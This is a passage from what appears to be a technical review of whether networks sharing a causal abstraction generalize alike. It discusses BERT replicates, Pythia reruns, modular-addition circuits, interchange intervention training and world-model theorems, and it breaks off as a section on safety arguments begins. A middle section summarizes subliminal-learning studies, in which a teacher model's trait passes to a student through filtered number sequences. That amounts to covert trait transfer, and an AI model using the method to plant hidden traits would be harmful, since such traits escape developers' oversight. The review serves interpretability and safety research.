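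Forecasting from internal states is harder. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Some agents saw only the transcript of the original run, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never whether one caused the other. These tools don't test a causal abstraction with swaps, so the result doesn't count directly against Huang and colleagues' method. But it shows that a description of what is active in one run may not reveal what would happen in another.

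Li and colleagues' position-based classifier for the list task came closer to forecasting, because it could identify questions where the abstraction would hold without using the model's internal state on those questions. A similar classifier for the price task would need training on some lira prompts, or on prompts with other changes of currency, before it could forecast anything about lira.

The experiments also look for errors in one model at a time. *Inside-Out* applies the general idea to choosing between several image models, using their circuits to estimate which will do best on new, unlabeled images. To compare two language models on lira prompts, researchers could run counterfactual simulation on a sample of them. If both models still used P and Q after the change of currency, with the same values, that would be some evidence that the models also agree on lira prompts that neither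 has processed.

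## Comparing trained models that behave alike in training

Researchers have often trained the same network several times, confirmed that the copies do equally well on ordinary inputs, and then compared them on unusual ones. Most of these experiments compare only the copies' behavior. A few also compare weights or algorithms, and one comes close to directly testing whether networks that share an abstraction generalize alike.

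### One hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the answer.

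On new MNLI pairs, the 100 networks all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Two networks with error rates of about 16% could disagree on up to 32% of the pairs, so these networks agreed much more than their accuracy alone guaranteed.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second. That answer is wrong for all of these types of example:

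| Type | Example | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the pilot. / The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook near the guard saw the clerks. / The clerks saw the guard. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The guards met the clerk who the cook hired. / The clerk met the cook. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
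| Two objects | The nurse met the pilot and the cook. / The pilot met the cook. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The pilot was called by the nurse. / The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The best and worst networks must have disagreed on about two-thirds of the swapped sentences. But almost all the networks failed on passives. They also agreed on sentences where the shortcut gives the right answer, with every network scoring at least 93%. So the networks generalized alike on some new inputs and very differently on others, and their MNLI scores didn't predict on which inputs they would differ.

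McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally attractive end points, and that small random differences decide which one a network reaches. Their experiment shows that networks with the same starting weights, the same training examples and nearly the same answers can still generalize differently. The experiment doesn't settle whether networks that share an abstraction can too, because nobody tested whether one H described all 100 networks. If some used word order and others ignored it, they didn't share the relevant algorithm.

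### A difference visible in the weights

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a sign of this divergence in the weights of the same 100 networks. They took two networks with weights A and B and tested the networks in between, which have weights

αA + (1 − α)B,  for α from 0 to 1.

If the in-between networks do about as well as A and B on ordinary data, the two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low error. If the error rises in the middle, a barrier separates them.

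The five networks that did best on the word-overlap examples in HANS were well connected to each other, and so were the five that did worst. Between the two groups there were barriers. Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the networks by the size of the barriers between them, using only ordinary MNLI data, and found that a network's group predicted its score on those HANS examples. The smaller group behaved as if sentences were unordered sets of words. The larger group was sensitive to syntax but tended to fall for a different shortcut, in which a sentence implies any clause it contains. (By that rule, "Unless the nurse slept, the pilot left" implies that the nurse slept.)

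Networks trained to recognize paraphrases formed similar groups. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, networks outside the main group were extremely rare.

This is better evidence than test scores for predicting how a network will generalize, and it requires no unusual inputs once the behavior of each group is known. But the groups also differed in ordinary performance, so the weights weren't the only clue. The method suits networks that start from one pretrained model, since earlier researchers had found barriers between networks trained from scratch even when they shared the same random starting weights. Networks in the same basin, which is a region of weights, may also carry out different algorithms.

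### Repeating the pretraining

The copies of BERT shared all their pretraining. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining itself. They released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size used the same text in different orders and started from different weights.

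Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across runs of the same size, except for two runs of the largest model, in which the training loss suddenly spiked. Agreement on individual questions was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. It settled at about 0.5. For two models that each choose equally often among four options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

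Some of this disagreement may be guesswork, since models this small get many questions wrong, so it isn't strong evidence that the runs learned different algorithms. Unlike HANS, the questions also weren't designed to differ from the training text in a particular way. But the result does show that matching averages can hide a lot of disagreement, as they did for the two equality networks that both scored 75% but failed on different inputs.

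Some of what the runs learn internally is more consistent. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott measured attention from each word or word piece to the one just before it, in nine runs of each of four Pythia sizes. Attention heads that specialize in this emerged at very similar points in training across runs of the same size. In larger models, they emerged earlier and faster and reached a higher peak.

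Trott's broader question is when two models can be said to have the same circuit. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so "head 2 in layer 4 does this" is a claim about one model only. He proposes five kinds of correspondence:

- functional: disabling the circuits has similar effects on behavior
- developmental: the circuits emerge at similar points in training
- positional: they occupy similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth
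- relational: their parts connect in similar ways, to each other and to the rest of the model
- configurational: they have similar weights

Causal abstraction is closest to the functional kind, but swaps are a stricter test than disabling a part. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and he notes that identifying their function would take a causal intervention. Even if every run has a working previous-token head, that head is one small part of a language model, so runs can share it and still answer many questions differently.

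### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks that do arithmetic allow a much closer comparison of algorithms. Modular addition wraps around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58, with 59 wrapping around to 0. They described two algorithms that reach perfect accuracy.

Both start by placing the numbers around a circle, with t at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gives each possible answer c the score

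cos( w(a + b − c) ),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. Its score is approximately

|cos( w(a − b)/2 )| × cos( w(a + b − c) ).

The extra factor shrinks toward zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their average is the center. The average of 2 and 8 is also the center, so a network that used only this average couldn't tell that the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

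Zhong and colleagues exposed the difference by removing circles. With three circles left, a clock network was still 100% accurate, while a pizza network fell to 91.4%. With one circle left, the pizza network was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. Since there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs, and both networks originally got them all right, they could not disagree on any input until the researchers removed circles.

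The algorithm a network learns depends largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the network's attention was learned rather than fixed and uniform. Mostly fixed attention led to the pizza algorithm, and mostly learned attention led to the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Some networks seemed to mix the two, and many did not arrange the numbers on circles.

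### One algorithm or two, depending on the level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets have only one number in common.

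This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use approximate sets instead. A neuron with a given frequency responds to numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, two of the frequencies were 3 and 17. On the circle with frequency 3, the neighbors of 10 are 30 and 49. On the circle with frequency 17, they are 3 and 17. If one neuron signals that the answer is 49, 10 or 30, and another that it is 3, 10 or 17, the answer must be 10. (Real neurons respond to wider sets, and more weakly toward the edges.)

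A network can clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones using a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found about this many in several types of network. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks generally stayed accurate. Later layers of deeper transformers needed a more complicated combination of waves.

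They accept that a clock circuit and a pizza circuit can compute these sets very differently, and compare them to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the two architectures don't learn distinct circuits. They studied all the neurons of each frequency together, across hundreds of circuits, and found that the two architectures' representations are geometrically and topologically equivalent.

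Much of the disagreement disappears once we say which H we mean. On the account in the 2025 universality paper, the possibilities run from coarse to fine:

| Internal variables of H | Networks that share it |
|---|---|
| Only the answer | All networks that add correctly |
| Approximate sets containing the answer, at some choice of frequencies | Clock and pizza networks |
| The same, at frequencies 3, 17 and 44 | Only networks that learned these frequencies |
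| The same, with a signal that weakens when a and b are opposite | Only pizza networks with these frequencies |

Fodor's point about economics applies here, since the coarser descriptions cover more networks by leaving out how each one works. But only the description in the last row lets us predict which sums a pizza network will start getting wrong if most of its circles are removed. Knowing only that two networks share the algorithm in the second row gives us no reason to expect one to stay more accurate than the other after the removal.

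The evidence for each row also differs from the evidence used to test causal abstraction in language models. It comes mainly from fitting formulas and measuring accuracy after replacing or removing parts of a network, rather than from swapping activations between two inputs. A high-level description can closely fit the activity of both networks even if no one has shown that its variables respond to interventions in the same way in both.

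### Traits that pass through strings of numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning show that details far below the level of any simple algorithm can affect how a model changes with further training. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B.

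Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student have in common, and a short calculation shows why these would matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + εd, where εd is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, their outputs differ by about εJd, where J is the matrix that says how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's output, with squared error and learning rate η, its weights change by about ηεJᵀJd. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction depends on

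d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student toward the teacher or at least not away from it. If the two start from different weights, J is different for each of them and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. It now seems that sharing starting weights greatly strengthens transfer but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The gains below are medians among those students only, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the text for the Pythia models and the collection of text for the OLMo models.

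| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Weights before pretraining, but not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, but not weights before pretraining | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, but it was again much weaker. Even between two Pythia models that began pretraining with identical weights, transfer was far weaker than between a model and its copy. Starting pretraining from the same random weights therefore matters less than having closely matched weights when the student starts learning from the teacher.

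Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies. The random numbers still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, compared with 5–36% in OLMo.

Other experiments have found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

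The effect can also be fragile within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when there were none. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did produce it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

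Two models could both fit the same H for continuing number sequences, yet training them on the same numbers could change their answers about animals by very different amounts. H would then leave out whatever causes that difference. This evidence is indirect, because nobody tested such an H in these models, and the experiments measured the effects of further training, not how two finished models respond to a new input.

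### Training networks to share a causal structure

Researchers can impose a common algorithm on networks instead of searching for one in trained networks. They do this with interchange intervention training, the method that corrected the failed swaps in the small AND network. Geiger and colleagues tried it on three tasks, each with a test set that differed systematically from the training data.

In the first task, the input is a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit points to one of the others, and the correct answer is the digit it points to. A 0, 1, 2 or 3 points to the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 to the bottom left, and a 7, 8 or 9 to the bottom right. H has a variable for the digit in each position. The training data never had a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, and it also lacked certain digits in the two bottom positions. The test set included the missing digits in those positions.

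Geiger and colleagues used two versions of the training. One copied a digit's state only into the same position in another image. The other also copied states between positions. For comparison, they trained a further network on new images made by exchanging quarters of existing ones. The table gives each network's accuracy and its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

| Training | Accuracy, training data | IIA, training data | Accuracy, shifted test | IIA, shifted test |
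|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 88.8% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Swaps within a position | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.6% | 99.0% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Recombined images | 99.4% | 98.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

The two middle rows come closest to a shared abstraction with divergent generalization. With the same H and the same alignment map, each network passed at least 99% of the swaps on the training data, so they disagreed on at most about 1.5% of those swaps. But on the shifted test, one was right on 93.9% of the images and the other on 0.1%, so they disagreed on at least 93.8%.

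The reason is probably the same as for the equality networks, where swaps could test only the states they produced. Swaps within a position never put a 2 in the top right, because no training image has one there. Swaps between positions can copy the state for a 2 from the bottom left, where 2s do occur, to the top right. This trains the network on a state much like the one that a held-out image will produce.

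The ordinary IIA scores didn't distinguish the two networks. A defender of shared abstractions could fairly reply that the successful network satisfies a richer H, in which a digit is represented the same way wherever it appears. But to detect that difference, researchers would have had to know which additional swaps to test.

The second task gives a network a map of a grid and a command, such as to walk to a small red circle. H has variables for the target's size, color and shape, and for its horizontal and vertical distance. Each figure is the percentage of test commands for which a network produced exactly the right sequence of actions, averaged over three trained networks. "Classifiers" means that Geiger and colleagues also trained the aligned neurons so that simple classifiers could predict H's variables from them.

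| New at test | Ordinary | Classifiers only | Swaps only | Swaps and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow squares | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Small cylinders | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
| Targets to the southwest | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| More than ten actions | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

Swaps helped most with new combinations of familiar properties. They helped very little with new directions and only slightly more with longer sequences, even though H covers both. Training a network toward the right algorithm on familiar inputs was therefore not enough to make it follow that algorithm on all inputs.

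In the third task, the model predicts how two artificial sentences are logically related. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT with swaps on one variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. When they aligned this variable with the middle or later layers, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100% on the evaluation set. Training on recombined sentences also gave perfect accuracy, but IIA remained very low. Two networks can therefore generalize equally well even when only one passes the swaps for a given H. The researchers tested only the locations they had chosen, so the other network may have stored the variable elsewhere.

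None of these studies measures how often networks that share the same tested abstraction agree on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues' method would make such an experiment fairly easy. Researchers could train many networks toward the same H from different starting weights, keep those that pass nearly all the swaps on the training data, and compare their answers to each shifted input. They could do the same with a second group that has the same ordinary accuracy but low IIA. If the first group agreed no more often than the second, the shared abstraction would not help predict agreement beyond what ordinary accuracy already predicts.

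## Assumptions under which shared structure does predict behavior

Until somebody runs that experiment, predicting one network's behavior from another that shares its H requires a further assumption. Assuming that H also abstracts both networks on the new inputs is sufficient, because the proof for exact abstraction then applies to those inputs too, but this assumes nearly everything we wanted to show. A useful assumption must be one we could believe before running the networks on the new inputs, and it must rule out pairs like the outline and color networks.

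A stricter definition of abstraction isn't enough by itself to make shared structure predict behavior. Lorenz and Tull define mechanism-level abstraction, under which each rule of H, not just the result of each intervention, must match a particular arrangement of the network's parts. The chain in which X2 causes the output would fail this test, because nothing in N₁ carries the value of X2 to X3. But the outline and color networks would still pass, because they are identical after the step that codes the objects. We need a further assumption about the new inputs, the networks' abilities, the structure of the data or the effects of training.

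### New inputs that stay close to the old ones

One possible assumption is that the new inputs differ from the tested ones only by a limited amount. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025) make this precise in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*. They call the distribution of outside influences on a causal model its environment, which for a neural network would be the distribution of inputs. Exact transformation, as usually defined, assumes one fixed environment, while a stricter version by Beckers and Halpern requires consistency in every possible environment. Felekis and colleagues require consistency in a limited set of environments.

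They look for the linear alignment map T that does best in the worst environment of the set:

minimize over T: the maximum over ρ in B(ε) of the average over interventions i of error(T, ρ, i).

B(ε) contains every environment ρ within a Wasserstein distance ε of the one estimated from data. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the version used here, moving a share p of the inputs by a distance r changes the distribution by at most r√p. Setting ε = 0.1 therefore allows moving every input by 0.1, or 1% of the inputs by 1.

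Suppose two networks have maps to the same H, with worst-case errors α1 and α2 over the same set of environments. If the error is a true distance, then in every environment in the set, the distributions of their translated outputs differ by at most α1 + α2 on average over interventions. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this bound covers untested inputs, as long as they are near enough to tested ones.

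For the equality networks, suppose all sixteen four-bit inputs are equally likely in testing. The input 2, 0, 1, 0 is at a distance of 1 from 1, 0, 1, 0, so a radius of 0.1 allows an environment in which 1% of the inputs are 2, 0, 1, 0. The −0.1 network gets that input wrong, which would count toward its worst-case error, but we can include the failure only if we know what the network does on that input. Felekis and colleagues can calculate such effects because they study linear models with known rules. In a large network, we would have to search the new inputs for failures and could never be sure we had found the worst one.

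The two theorems guarantee only that, with high probability, a large enough radius covers the environment the data came from. They account for sampling error but don't establish how far a later shift will go or how large the worst-case error will be. If the distributions aren't assumed to be normal, the required radius shrinks very slowly as the amount of data grows in models with many variables. With six variables, halving the radius takes about 64 times as much data.

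The experiments used two simulated models of lung cancer, one reduced from three variables to two and the other from six to three. These are the abstraction errors when the outside influences followed normal distributions:

| Training | Small model, clean data | Small model, noisy data | Larger model, clean data | Larger model, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for shift | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
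| Radius from the theorem, 0.11 | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| Radius 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| Radius 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

The theorem's radius gave little or no protection against noise, and in the small model it did worse than making no allowance at all. The large improvements came from radii at least eighteen times bigger. The theorem doesn't supply these, so a user would need some idea of how large the shift will be to choose one. Without the assumption of normal distributions, the best radius reduced the error on noisy data by only 9% in the small model and 24% in the larger one.

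The error also compares distributions, and two networks can have the same distribution of outputs while giving different answers to individual inputs. Requiring consistency in every environment rules this out, because some environments supply the same input every time, but it again assumes that H holds everywhere. The method also requires a known causal graph and a known correspondence between interventions, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a large neural network.

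### Success under many shifts

We might instead assume that both models perform well under a wide range of changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable or adding a constant to it, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent is told which shift has occurred but can't retrain.

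Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, and the best decision depends on the environment. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such tasks, we can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policy alone. The model covers everything that influences utility, and its error is zero for a perfect agent. For an imperfect agent, the model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

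The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. A perfect agent takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%. Let p be the natural chance of rain. We test the agent under a series of shifts with different values of q. In each shift, somebody makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the chance of rain becomes q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.11 to 0.27.

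Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, we can recover P from the policy with an error of at most

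√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.011 when n = 5,001.

The method again infers probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, we could ask the agent to bet on whether an action will work more than k times in 50 tries. If it bets yes for every k up to 34 and no from 35 on, it is acting as if the action works about 70% of the time. The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to these conditions and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

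So if two agents do well enough under all these shifts in the same environment, their policies encode nearly the same causal model. This infers shared structure from good generalization, which is the reverse of the inference we want. We can also predict much of the agents' behavior from the starting assumption alone, without looking inside either of them, because both must make the best choice wherever a different one would by itself reduce performance by more than δ.

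### Shared world models and different behavior

Richens and Everitt also prove a result that looks like the converse. Given an approximate causal model of the environment, one can derive a policy whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error. But it doesn't follow that every system containing the model will act on such a policy.

One reason agents with the same causal model can behave differently is that they can have different goals. Two agents may both put the chance of rain at 20%, but if one wants to stay dry and the other likes getting wet, the first will take an umbrella and the second won't. The converse result holds for any utility function that depends on the modeled variables, so the same causal model supports both policies.

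An agent may also fail to use the information its policy contains. Richens, Abel and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it in a specific way, such as for planning. Geiger and colleagues point out that theorems of this kind, like Conant and Ashby's, don't restrict how we map the agent onto the model or specify how the model's states appear inside the agent.

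Finally, two agents can share a model that is accurate in one environment but doesn't determine what happens in another. Suppose the state includes two variables, X and Y, that change in the same time step. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving between states are almost always compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X. An agent can therefore be optimal for every goal in that environment without knowing which variable causes the other.

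For example, X might be smoke and Y a smoke alarm. Somebody presses the alarm's test button. An agent that treats smoke as the cause of the alarm stays in the building, while one that treats the alarm as the cause of smoke leaves. We could not have foreseen this disagreement from the predictive model they shared before the shift.

Richens and Everitt show that no training method can guarantee a classifier low regret under all shifts in its features and labels unless the training data, or a further assumption, determines which causes which. If neither does, two networks trained on the data may still generalize alike, but the data and their success on it give us no reason to expect it.

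The three-gate circuit describes how a network computes its answer, whereas the causal models in these theorems describe the network's environment. Successful swaps on the tested domain are not evidence that the network does well under every shift.

### Concepts that the data makes stable

Some internal variables may be hard for a good predictor to avoid. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the relationship between the observations with a latent variable, which is something they infer instead of observing. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

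- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because a natural latent can be learned from each observation alone, so it contains only information the observations share. All shared information passes through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

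The approximate version measures the errors in bits. Let m be the amount by which Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let r be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one observation. Then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ m + 2r,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains once we know Bob's.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws one at random and flips it in two batches of nine. Alice's latent is which coin was drawn. Given the coin, the two batches are independent, so her latent satisfies mediation exactly. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, about 0.0046 bits of uncertainty about the coin, out of the 1 bit needed to identify it. If Bob's latent also satisfies mediation exactly, knowing it leaves at most 0.0092 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.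 With only one flip per batch, the uncertainty after seeing one batch rises to 0.47 bits and the bound to 0.94 bits, so Bob's latent might tell us almost nothing about hers.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. Alice's variable is now the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The coin's true bias therefore determines Alice's variable to within about 0.12 bits. Alice's variable doesn't determine the bias, since 600 heads and 900 heads give the same majority but suggest different biases. Her variable satisfies redundancy approximately but not mediation, so it isn't a natural latent.

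The theorem doesn't determine how Alice and Bob will treat a new kind of coin. Suppose each batch has 100 flips, and one network reports the mostly-heads coin when there are more than 50 heads, the other when there are more than 70. With the two coins from the original bag, they practically always agree, so each network's variable is almost exactly a function of the other's. That relationship fails for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, where the networks disagree on about 96% of batches.

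The theorem also doesn't cover what each agent does with its variable. Alice might bet on heads whenever Bob bets on tails. Bob's model could contain the information without using it, as the language model with an extra gender neuron did.

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect natural latents in many different systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, so a system that can pass on only limited information will often represent it. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines on its own, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. They offer this intuition without proof. If it is right, it would help explain why models share concepts, which some of the safety arguments in the next section depend on. It would still leave open how two models apply a shared concept to a borderline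 case.

### Training that favors short rules

N⁺, the network with a special case added, seemed unlikely because training rarely produces such special cases. More generally, if training favors short, general algorithms, a simple H that fits a network on the tested inputs will probably fit it on new ones too.

Suppose the probability that training produces a rule f is proportional to 2^−K(f), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest description of f. If two rules fit the training data and one is ten bits longer, the longer rule is 1,024 times less likely. If these are the only possible rules, two separately trained networks have a 99.8% chance of learning the same one. The chance is 56% if the rules differ by one bit and 50% if their descriptions are equally long. The choice between outline and color is probably close to the 50% case, since the two rules seem about equally simple.

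A simplicity prior predicts typical cases better than it rules out exceptions. If a particular exception adds 20 bits to a rule's description, it is about a million times less likely than the plain rule. But there could be a million different exceptions of that length, and together they would be as likely as the plain rule. If each affected a different input, a network would have an exception somewhere half the time, though the chance of one on any given input would be about one in two million. These exceptions would matter mainly to someone searching for a failure rather than choosing inputs at random.

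Early evidence that training tends to favor general algorithms came from grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and co-authors studied grokking in 2023 in small transformers that learned modular addition. Geiger and colleagues cite this work as suggestive evidence that general algorithms gradually replace memorized solutions. However, the new examples were sums of the same kind as the training examples. Later comparisons of clock and pizza networks showed that two networks can get every such sum right and still respond differently to damage.

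More recent evidence is mixed. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mingard and co-authors as part of the evidence that neural networks generalize in line with principles of compression. They also cite a 2025 paper by Wendong and co-authors that connects compression with meaningful causal variables. Llama uses the same addition step for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which fits these principles. But language models use a mixture of retrieval rules on long lists, which doesn't fit, because one exact rule would have been enough. Large models may have room for several overlapping methods, in which case a short H would describe only part of what they do.

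A deeper problem is that a rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. A rule that is short to write down may be hard to implement in a network's weights, and vice versa. As we saw, whether a network used the clock or the pizza algorithm depended largely on how much of its attention was learned. To use simplicity as evidence, we'd need to know what is simple for a given architecture and training method. Geiger and colleagues similarly conclude that predicting new behavior requires understanding how a system learns.

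The lookup table behind the triviality theorem lets even a very short H fit a network that works quite differently. A fairer measure than the length of H alone would also count the lengths of the alignment map and a list of the failed swaps. Even then, a simple H would cover only the steps after the encoding, so the three-gate circuit is equally short whether the early layers code objects by outline or by color.

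A preference for short rules can also favor the wrong rule. The word-overlap shortcut is simpler than working out who did what, and nearly all the copies of BERT made the errors it leads to on passive sentences. But their scores varied widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped, so the preference wasn't strong enough to determine which rule they followed.

| Assumption, added to a shared H | What follows | Can we check it in a real network? |
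|---|---|---|
| New inputs come from an environment within a known distance of the tested one, and both worst-case errors there are small | The networks' output distributions are close throughout that range | Partly. We can compare samples of inputs, but finding the worst-case error requires a search |
| Both networks have low regret under a large set of shifts | They make the same choice wherever a mistake would be costly, and their policies encode similar causal models | Only by testing the shifts, which already reveals the behavior |
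| The networks make the same predictions about the data, and each has a natural latent for the same observations | Each latent is nearly a function of the other on that data | In small examples. The uncertainties are hard to estimate for text or images |
| Training strongly favors short rules, and one rule that fits is much shorter than the rest | Separately trained networks probably follow the same rule | Not directly. We can train many copies and see how often they agree on new inputs |

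## Safety arguments that rest on shared internal structure

Developers and safety researchers already cite a model's internal structure as evidence of how it will behave, and each of their arguments depends on one of these assumptions or a similar one.

### From a harmless mechanism in tests to conduct in deployment

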